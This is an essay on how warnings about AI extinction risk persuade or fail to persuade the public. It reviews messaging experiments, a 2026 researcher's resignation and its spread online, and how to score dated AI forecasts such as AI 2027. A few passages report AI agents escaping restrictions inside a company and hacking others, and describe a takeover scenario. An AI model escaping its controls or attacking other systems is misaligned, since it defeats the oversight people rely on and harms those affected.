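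Most of this research is about health risks, which people can often reduce on their own. A smoker who reads a frightening leaflet can quit, and she will benefit even if nobody else quits. Someone who reads that superintelligence will kill everyone cannot ban it on her own, and her letter to a senator will help only if many other people write too. Warnings of extinction therefore tend to describe a severe threat but give the reader little she can do about it.

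Climate campaigners have had a similar problem. They often hoped that informing people would change their behaviour, but Maskell (2022) cites considerable evidence that information alone does little to change it. She contrasts fear with hope, which also comes from uncertainty about the future but encourages people to pursue a goal.

### Beliefs and concern

The largest experiments on AI warnings tested whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 3,000 people split evenly between the United States and Britain in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI's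 existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so the groups read about different subjects in similarly sober prose.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the effect was 0.31 points, but this was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

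Headlines about existential risk mostly did not make people less concerned about immediate harms, as they should have if people could only worry a fixed amount. In the first experiment, the headlines also made AI seem slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. The only sign of a trade-off came in the second experiment, where they lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of significance after correction. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment, where participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact.

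This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias and lost jobs. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. It might still do so inside institutions, because a newspaper has one front page and a regulator has limited staff, even if readers can care about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same reservation about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

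In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested stronger material than five headlines. They gave 100 Americans a packet they labelled "Doomsday", which contained unedited excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risk and serious social harm. One passage compares AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons and warns that the clock is ticking. The researchers kept the answers of the 97 people who passed a comprehension test and compared their views before and after reading.

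These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive, and they lost some confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data would be if views had changed with how probable they would be if views had stayed the same. The ratio was about 147,000 to 1 for AI's effect on society and 37 to 1 for safety testing. These ratios don't measure how far opinion moved, since a small shift that almost everyone makes can produce a very large Bayes factor.

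The packet barely changed views on whether AI would replace human workers or on how far users or developers are to blame when AI causes harm. The evidence was inconclusive on whether it changed views about whether humans could lose control of AI, which one might expect a packet called "Doomsday" to affect most.

The study's comparison was also rather rough, because it used readers' own earlier answers rather than the answers of people who had read something else. The questions about safety testing were different after the reading, and that difference may explain some of the change in answers. The result on AI's effect on society is firmer because the researchers asked the same question before and after the reading.

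The packet was a side test to confirm that a single reading session could change anyone's mind. In the main experiment, 718 people read neutral articles about AI in one of two versions. One version made AI sound human, for instance by saying nobody fully understands how models "think", while the other referred to the "mechanisms" behind them. The wording made almost no difference to readers' opinions. Hou and colleagues suggest that substance may matter more than style. This is plausible, though a few human-sounding verbs are a small part of what makes a warning alarming.

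A live talk can also change minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an evening event at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the argument for 35 minutes with a moderator who raised objections, and then took questions. Soares also co-wrote the study, so he was evaluating his own talk as an advocate for its argument.

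Eighty-nine people answered the same questions before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but 54 of the 89 did not change their answer, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the fifteen people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. They also became noticeably more confident in their answers. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the evening itself seems to have caused the difference. One explanation is that the experts had heard the argument before and were more interested in the moderator's objections, but ten people are too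 few to support that with much confidence.

The newcomers were also not typical members of the public. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate on arrival was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. Some may have agreed with the speaker out of politeness, even though the poll was anonymous. Like the Zurich and New York experiments, the survey cannot show whether anyone still held the new opinion a week later.

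### Support for policies

One of the Harvard questions repeated the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement among the audience rose from 93% before the talk to 96% after it, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same statement. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did.

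These groups differ too much for the figures to show a trend. The figures are also weak evidence of people's views on policy, since a voter can agree that preventing extinction is a global priority without giving anything up or thinking about it again.

Alarming messages can change what people think of specific policies. In an online experiment, Brodeur found that negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulation and lowered support for government subsidies. It hardly mattered whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. The experiment did not test warnings of extinction, which might work differently.

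The research firm Engagious ran dial tests of warnings that covered both present harms and catastrophe. Focus group members turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions from moment to moment. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

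In the July script, the researchers told participants that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August round, the researchers replaced this argument with an account of the cyberattacks in the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they stopped treating the future risks as implausible fearmongering.

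This fits the theory of fear appeals, in which a threat has to seem likely before it can frighten anyone. But the researchers changed more than the incident between the rounds. They dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber, because users did not think this was happening to them, and argued instead that AI is dehumanising. They also openly admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. They give no group sizes or percentages and do not name a sponsor, so the tests are a good starting point for an experiment but cannot be used to estimate how well the story works.

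More surprisingly, participants in the July round supported the six measures on offer whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In the final script, these were government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass their own safety laws, and more say for citizens over data centres. Conservatives accepted them grudgingly, but liked each one better than the idea of "more regulation". If this holds for the wider public, people who want measures on this scale may not need to persuade voters that AI could kill them. People who want an international ban on superintelligence would still need to, since concerns about jobs and privacy hardly justify one.

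Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script, which did badly. Participants did not believe its promises about health, food and the economy, or that AI would solve its own energy problem. The idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children did not appeal to them either. Reassuring messages can apparently seem as implausible as alarming ones. But Engagious treated this script as the opposition to its pro-safety one, so a committed optimist might have made a better case.

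### Willingness to act

Campaigners ran both of the main tests, and in each one messages about extinction were the least effective at getting people to act, which is what campaigners need.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition, contact a representative or take similar action. Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and another works at the campaign agency Blue State. The team wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered fifteen questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

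Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Forced choices of this kind show which messages people prefer, but not whether they would act on any of them. Respondents had to favour some messages and reject others, even if all eighteen stirred them or they had never signed a petition. Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say on a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Without it, people chose messages on that theme as best and worst about equally often. Better-written messages might similarly raise the average for existential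 risk.

The Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026) includes the Lab's own short account of the trial. The researchers compared eleven arguments, on subjects ranging from biased algorithms and surveillance to extinction. Environmental damage made people most willing to act, scoring 100 on the Lab's index. Job losses ranked much lower, with 58, and extinction came last, with 14. The index is probably relative, because the top score is exactly 100, so the 14 should not be read as the percentage of people who would act.

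Anger was more closely associated with willingness to act than fear or anxiety was. This is a correlation, and the angriest people may have been more willing to act before they read anything. Still, it suggests that campaigners who try to frighten people may be appealing to the wrong emotion. People get angry more easily with a company that takes a town's water than with a machine that does not yet exist.

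The message that alarms people most may not be the one that moves them to act. *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Transformer's article on a London protest, reported another Social Change Lab finding, that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Someone who chose a campaign theme by asking people what frightened them would have picked weapons and missed the environment.

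The Lab did this research for campaigners. In its Manifund funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it promised evidence that AI safety advocates and their funders could use immediately, and listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its donors over the previous year. That fund has since put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI, so the success of the environmental argument is convenient for the fund. The failure of the extinction argument deserves some extra trust because it disappoints the people who produced the result. Trippenbach and colleagues count themselves among the AI safety community and expect other members to find the result counterintuitive, since warnings of mortal danger had moved all of them to act.

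An average can hide a message's strong effect on a few people. If a message has no effect on ninety-nine people but leads one to become a full-time organiser, it will do badly in a survey but very well at starting a movement. The tests show that extinction is a poor theme for persuading a large public to take small actions, but not that it is a poor way to recruit a few committed people.

### Why extinction scores badly

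Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The message test did not test any of these, and some of the evidence counts against the first. In focus groups on children, a theme that did well, participants kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides had prompted public alarm about chatbots, so they were not avoiding the subject of death.

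Trippenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion and policy. They attribute this to nuclear war being less abstract than an AI takeover, because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities. That may well be right, but it supports their third explanation, not their first.

Other research suggests that a story can make up for some of the missing experience. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment in which stories about AI risk raised more concern when they had an identifiable victim, because they were more vivid. It reports that the most compelling story was about one victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. A weapon like that could kill a great many people, so a warning about mass death need not be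 abstract. Such a story is harder to write about extinction, which has not happened and would leave no survivors.

The theory of fear appeals suggests a further explanation, that people see little they can do about superintelligence. Nobody can point to a victory over it like the one against the huge data centre Meta wanted to build in the Dutch town of Zeewolde. A data centre needs planning permission, a water permit and the approval of local politicians, and residents can turn up and object to all three. Waging Nonviolence recounts how the objectors in Zeewolde lost the first council vote and then won almost everything else, until Meta gave up in 2022.

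Helplessness and abstraction would produce the same ranking, and the published accounts of the two tests do not distinguish between them. An experiment could do so by giving half the readers of each message a specific action with a record of success, giving the other half none, and checking whether the extinction message did as well as the others among readers given an action. If it did, finding a better remedy would matter more for campaigners than changing the subject.

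Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that three years of prominent warnings have not produced a mass movement. That is true, but three years of headlines about jobs had not produced one by late 2025 either. It is also unclear whether the warnings have made people more or less worried. Trippenbach and colleagues say that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60% in various polls, while some advocates cite Seismic's polling as evidence that concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years.

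Seismic conducted its five-country survey in June 2025. A single survey cannot measure a two-year change, so the reported fall in concern must come from a comparison with an earlier poll. Differences in wording or in the people asked could account for much of the gap. The claim that concern has held steady has a similar weakness, because it also compares different polls. Neither claim is good evidence that years of warnings have changed how many people worry.

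### What people do

Very few studies of AI messages have measured action. The Social Change Lab gave its participants a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter signed, but that total does not show which arguments led them to sign. Hoes and Gilardi also included a petition in their experiments, but their article reports only how people rated the risks. The best evidence on action comes from research on climate change.

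Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries for *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024). One was a deliberately gloomy account of what climate change will do. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort. To measure effort, they gave people a tedious number-sorting task and paid to plant real trees when participants completed enough of it.

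Of the eleven interventions, the gloomy message raised people's willingness to share the most, by 12.1%. Bringing the danger closer to people's own lives strengthened belief the most, and writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, each by less than 3%. None of the eleven increased tree planting, and the gloomy message reduced it.

A campaigner who judged that message by how widely it spread would have considered it a great success. The message also reduced tree planting, but this does not prove that gloom makes people give up. Several of the other messages and exercises reduced tree planting too, so some participants may have been tired of the study by the time they reached the number-sorting task. Sorting numbers is also an unusual kind of climate action, and someone who found it pointless might still vote or march.

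The other climate experiment was a field trial of Facebook advertisements for local climate events in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Ganga Shreedhar, Joshua Hinton and Laura Thomas-Walters ran it with the protest group Extinction Rebellion and described it in their paper *Tell don't ask*. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) reports that the trial reached over 350,000 users. Some saw an urgent instruction to take part, which did better than the polite invitation shown to others.

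This trial and the tree-planting experiment changed different things, so their results don't conflict over whether urgency works. The gloomy message in the tree-planting experiment described how bad climate change would be and left people to draw their own conclusions. The Facebook advertisement told people to come to a local event, which is something specific that almost anyone nearby could do. Its urgency was about the action, so a campaigner can be just as urgent about attending a meeting on AI without saying that everyone is going to die.

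## How a warning spreads: the Coxon resignation of September 2026

In the experiments, researchers decided who saw each message. Outside experiments, a warning spreads only if people pass it on, and most warnings about AI don't get far. One that did came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. He did this work first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered the more cautious company, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Accounts of how long he stayed at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months.

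On 8 September 2026 Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned and was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought their safety work was inadequate under the pressure of a race, but Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he did not call it fake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but carry on because they expect everyone else to behave worse.

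The first post had 70 million views by the following evening, according to PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), and 142 million after about a day and a half, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. It had 169 million by 13 September, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), and the same number two days later, when Osterhout reproduced it in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026). So more than four-fifths of those views came in roughly the first 36 hours. Huamani's Associated Press report, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), says the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can account for several.

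Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was right about what people there believe. He estimated the risk at more than 10% within a decade, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He thought the risk from current models was low. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account.

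Amodei told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Paddo objects that the two men agreed only about the danger. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, but Amodei had written the day before that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Paddo also complains that Amodei's plan lets Anthropic set its own pace, although Coxon had said that no private company should make such a decision alone. The plan's first step does let Anthropic do this, but the later steps call for coordination among companies and governments, which is close to what Coxon wanted.

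Politicians responded faster than Amodei. Within about two days, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually stresses the need to beat China, had called the risk "scary as hell" and said AI needs guardrails. The Democratic senator Chris Murphy described a "blind race to build a death machine first". Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

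### Why this warning and not the earlier ones

More senior people had given similar warnings before, with much less effect. Lichtenberg compares Coxon with Geoffrey Hinton and two safety researchers who resigned, Jan Leike from OpenAI and Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic.

| Warning | Central claim | Views on X | American opinion at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, May 2023 | General AI may be nearer than he had thought; 10–20% chance of catastrophe | No comparable figure; he spoke to the New York Times | Mostly astonishment at ChatGPT |
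| Leike, May 2024 | Safety has "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million | Little tracked opposition to data centres |
| Sharma, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours | Opposition to data centres becoming the majority view |
| Coxon, September 2026 | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | 169 million in five days | At least 71% against a local data centre |

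Leike's post was milder than Coxon's, though Lichtenberg calls the two "nearly identical". Leike complained about one company's priorities, and the line that people quote mentions no deaths. Sharma's best-known line gives neither a cause nor a date. Coxon said what might happen, how soon, and who believed it. Amrith Ramkumar, the Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed him, told PBS News Hour that the severity of the claim was one reason it drew wide attention. Severity can't be the whole reason, because Yudkowsky and Soares had published a more extreme claim a year earlier and sold many books without prompting a similar response in the Senate.

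There is also little sign that Coxon's wording made people unusually likely to share his post. Sharma's post drew roughly one repost for every 200 views, and Coxon's about one for every 1,000. The comparison is unfair to Coxon, because a post that spreads far beyond its author's followers reaches people who are less interested, but it does not support the idea that readers found his wording more compelling.

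Paddo thinks the warning spread because of the replies, since an endorsement from the head of alignment science, with a number attached, turned one man's claim into a disclosure. Hubinger's reply could have had this effect because it came before most of the views, but Amodei's came too late, when the view count had almost stopped rising. Hubinger may also have replied partly because the post was already spreading widely, in which case its reach helped produce the confirmation. Paddo slightly overstates the contrast with the silence that met earlier resignations, since Sam Altman publicly agreed with Leike in 2024 that OpenAI had more to do. And in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Anthropic co-founders, had signed a letter on slowing development without provoking a comparable political response.

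The public had grown warier of AI. In April, Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* cited a Pew finding that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and a Gallup finding that only 22% of Generation Z were excited about it. Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, had become a particular grievance. Lichtenberg reports that Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all dated the turn in opinion to February and March 2026, when an even three-way split became majority opposition. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% said that rapidly building data centres was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Gallup and The Economist/YouGov each found that at least 71% opposed a data centre in their own area, making data centres less popular than nuclear power plants.

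People acted on these views. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. CNBC had counted 48 in all of 2025, though the two tallies may not use the same definition. Missouri voters removed half of a city council over a $6 billion project. Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, governors from opposite parties who had welcomed the industry, moved over the summer to pause or restrict construction.

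All these polls predate the resignation, so they describe what Coxon's audience already thought and cannot show whether he changed its mind. People who object to a higher electricity bill may not be more receptive to a warning about extinction. But that grievance may have made them readier to believe the worst of AI companies, which would be enough for them to share an accusation against two such companies.

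The events of the summer link everyday dislike of AI more directly to fear of losing control of it. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) give the sequence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a post for the first anniversary of their book. AI agents began escaping their restrictions inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed part of this at the end of July, and outside investigators reported in August that it had been much worse. Anthropic had a similar, milder incident. Sharma had no such events to cite in February. By August, the Hugging Face attack was helping to win over sceptics in Engagious's dial tests.

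Coxon also had help. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026), a critic of the movements behind AI safety, writes that the publicity appears to have been coordinated. Paddo sees an ordinary press embargo, the kind anyone leaving with a message would arrange. Either way, the preparation explains a strong first hour better than it explains 169 million views, because many well-prepared announcements get little attention.

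The message, the replies, the audience and the launch all changed together in this single case, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The incidents made an old argument look like a description of recent news, which seems the best explanation of why politicians took the claim seriously. The exact size of the audience may have depended heavily on chance.

### How cascades work

Chance matters because people take cues from one another. Economists call one form of this an information cascade. Suppose villagers hear a rumour that their well is contaminated, and at first the rumour is as likely to be true as false. Each villager tastes the water in private and judges it correctly two times out of three. They then decide one after another, in full view of the others, whether to boil their water.

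The first villager thinks her water tastes odd and boils it. The second tastes it too and does the same. The third thinks his water is fine, but he reasons that two neighbours must have tasted something and that their two impressions outweigh his one, so he boils his as well. The fourth knows that the third would have boiled his water whatever he tasted, so she learns nothing from his choice. Like him, she has only the first two villagers' choices and her own taste to go on, so she boils her water too, as does everyone after her.

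If two villagers independently notice a bad taste in the well water, the chance that the well is contaminated rises from 50% to 80%. When a thousand villagers are boiling their water, the chance is still 80%, because the other 998 have added no information. A newcomer who saw a thousand worried villagers would probably think the well was almost certainly contaminated.

If the first two villagers disagree, their evidence cancels out and the process starts again with the third. On these assumptions, a clean well causes a general alarm one time in five, and a contaminated well four times in five. In the remaining fifth of contaminated cases, the villagers keep drinking bad water because the first pair to agree happened to taste nothing. Chance in the early tastings can therefore spread a false warning or stop a true one, so a resignation that hardly anyone noticed may still have been a valid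 warning.

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a second process, the availability cascade. It works because people tend to judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, and it does not require them to reason about what others know. Someone voices a fear, others repeat it and journalists cover the repetition. The danger then comes to mind more easily, so it seems more likely, and more people talk about it. Social pressure can add to this when people with doubts keep quiet to avoid looking callous.

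This second process does not depend on whether the original fear was justified. In The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026), a computer scientist confesses to a prank from his first year at university. He and some friends told a room full of students writing term papers that a computer virus was spreading. The students ejected their disks, pulled the cables out of computers they had already switched off, screamed and ran. The pranksters immediately realised what they had done but could not contain the panic. A real virus would have produced the same scene. Lichtenberg rightly concludes that the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that his claim is more credible than Sharma's or Hinton's.

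The two models differ on how a cascade begins. In the village, true alarms start more often than false ones because the first people to act have tasted the water. So it matters whether the first people to endorse a warning know something their audience does not, as Hubinger, Marks and Benton did. Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people reveal a belief they had kept private once they see others reveal theirs. This gives the public new information, which copying does not. The replies from Hubinger, Marks and Benton are good evidence for Coxon's claim about what people inside the companies think, but much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone, because colleagues who have read the same arguments and watched the same experiments do not form their views independently. The millions of people who shared the post added no evidence for either claim.

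### The complaint about a remedy

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, describes hearing about Coxon's post in a group chat of reporters, none of whom cover technology. An arts reporter asked her what to do about the impending apocalypse, and Forlini found no answer in the post. She complains that Coxon proposed no legislation and named no project to shut down or manager who should resign. She also wanted proof, such as emails showing that executives had ignored a particular danger. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", which she expected to lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not a whistleblower, because he had revealed nothing about either company that was not already public.

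The complaint about proof is partly fair. Coxon accused the companies of a reckless strategy that they pursue openly, and an internal email would do little to establish that. But he also claimed that executives speak more fearfully in private than in the press, and a few examples would have helped support that claim.

Coxon did propose remedies. In his sixth post, he wrote that solving the problem "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026) also attributes this idea to him. The Straits Times reports his view that no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. According to Ramkumar, he and like-minded people want the United States and China to reach an agreement. Coxon also asked researchers at the companies to consider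 calling for different conditions instead of putting their heads down.

These proposals are broad, and he did not say how long a ban should last, what would end it or how anyone would enforce it. A larger problem is that he addressed them to governments and a few thousand researchers, but most of his readers belonged to neither group. People like the arts reporter therefore received a fear appeal without being given anything to do about it. Other people on social media filled that gap by telling readers to call their legislators.

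Forlini suggests that a resignation with few details sets an easier precedent for other researchers, who might otherwise feel they needed detailed evidence before speaking. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, might also have found it harder to endorse a detailed accusation against one executive.

### What the post changed

Asking whether each person had started before 8 September helps to separate what the post caused from what merely followed it. By this test, the post clearly prompted the immediate statements from Cruz and Murphy, as well as that of Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who wrote that he hoped "warnings like these" would persuade his colleagues to regulate AI quickly. Without the post, these politicians might have said something similar later, but not that week. However, according to Axios, the Hugging Face incident had already rattled Washington.

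Other responses continued earlier work. Ted Lieu, another Democratic congressman, renewed an existing push for an AI "kill switch". Coxon gave Sanders a larger audience, but he had already proposed a ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on data centres. Reports disagree about whether his new bill, which would suspend AI development until a federal regulator exists, came before or after the resignation. An AFP story in The Straits Times on 9 September says that he and Representative Greg Casar had introduced it that month, but the Associated Press reported a day later that he would introduce it soon.

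Amodei's essay is a harder case. It appeared four days after the resignation, and his remark on CNN was plainly an answer to Coxon. But Amodei had already signed the July letter asking Washington to support a coordinated slowdown, and both reasons he gave in the essay predated the resignation. Paddo adds that the essay had a coordinated launch involving four chief executives, which would be hard to arrange in four days without earlier planning. The resignation may have hurried the essay or sharpened its wording, but it probably did not change Amodei's mind.

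The White House accord followed three weeks after the post, but the administration had already begun work on a voluntary framework for reviewing models in August, and OpenAI had suspended training of its latest models for two weeks that month. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" in a blog post at about the time Coxon resigned. Paddo counts this among the replies to Coxon, but Forlini dates it to earlier that week, so it may well have come first.

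The post had much less effect on legislation than on what politicians said. The day after the resignation, Ramkumar warned that the many people now demanding regulation agreed on very little about what it should contain, even within the House and the Senate. At the end of November, Amodei was still proposing principles for a federal law, which suggests that Congress had not settled on one. On 2 December, Mowshowitz was still asking what concrete steps pacing would require and which of them anyone was taking.

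## What makes a warning credible: past predictions and motives

Hardly anyone who read Coxon's posts could check whether AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. When people can't check a claim, they usually judge the person making it. They ask whether that person, or others like them, have been right before, and what that person stands to gain. Both questions are sensible, but people often read too much into the answers.

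### What quiet years prove

A prediction that AI will end in disaster can't be proved wrong unless it includes a date, because the disaster could always come later. If a speaker predicts disaster by 2030 and none occurs, how much credibility they should lose depends on how probable they said it was.

Suppose one group of researchers says that each year brings a 30% chance of an AI catastrophe, and another says 3%. Both mean an event that most people would survive and notice, such as one that causes a million deaths. A listener has no idea which group is right, so she gives each a 50% chance. Then two years pass without a catastrophe. The chance of that was 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, if the 30% group is right, and 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94%, if the 3% group is right. She should now weigh the groups in proportion to those figures, which gives the 30% group a 49 ÷ (49 + 94), or 34%, chance of being right.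 After ten years without a catastrophe, she should give it less than 4%.

Suppose a researcher sees a 10% chance of catastrophe over the next twenty years, and a sceptic sees none. If the risk is spread evenly, only about one percentage point of it falls in the first two years. Two years without a catastrophe are then 99% likely if the researcher is right and certain if the sceptic is. A listener who began by thinking each equally likely to be right should still give the researcher a 49.7% chance of being right after those two years, and a 47% chance even if all twenty years pass without a catastrophe.

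People who say disaster is very likely soon should expect to lose trust quickly when nothing happens, though two years without a disaster are not enough to refute them. Sceptics point out that there has been no catastrophe since 2023. This is a good argument against anyone who expected one by now, but it barely counts against Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade, because even ten years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against that estimate.

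A prediction that gives a date but no probability is harder to score. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, events will probably clearly falsify that prediction by the middle of that year. But the article also notes that it is unclear what probability Anthropic meant, since only some of its statements, such as "we expect", sound like more than 50%. A miss should reduce trust in Anthropic a good deal if it meant 90%, and very little if it meant 30%.

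Years without a disaster are even weaker evidence against a conditional warning. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and nobody has built it yet. In the comments on *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader worries that this rewards people for giving no timetable. Another replies that listeners learn to treat such people as useless predictors. People can't earn trust through correct predictions if they never make one that could prove wrong, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on their arguments.

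A third commenter points out that a predicted harm may fail to occur because people heeded the warning. That is sometimes true, but anyone whose prediction failed can claim it. Anyone who makes this defence should be able to say what people did in response and how it stopped the harm.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known dated forecast about AI is AI 2027, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025 with colleagues at the non-profit AI Futures Project. In it, companies automate all coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. In the darker ending, the superintelligence outwits world leaders and destroys humanity. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read the scenario.

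Kokotajlo had already published predictions about AI in a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader who missed the post's date might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years.

The year in the title of AI 2027 caused a lasting misunderstanding. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on a podcast, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the team had tried to describe what they thought most likely on the big questions, then filled in details that were each unlikely. He recalled giving something like 10% or 20% to the AI systems' particular goals in the story. The most likely year for an event (the mode) can also be well before the year by which it has a 50% chance of happening (the median). If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and each of the next few years 10%, her mode is 2027 but her median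 is 2030.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists both men's median forecasts over the years for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. The April 2026 figures below apply the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) announced in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
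|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (AI 2027 published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Newspapers noticed when the dates moved later. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project complained that several papers with similar stories had compared its old mode with its new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. It admitted that it had not reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently. The headline was also misleading because Kokotajlo had changed his mind about when AI could write code by itself, not about whether it would destroy humanity.

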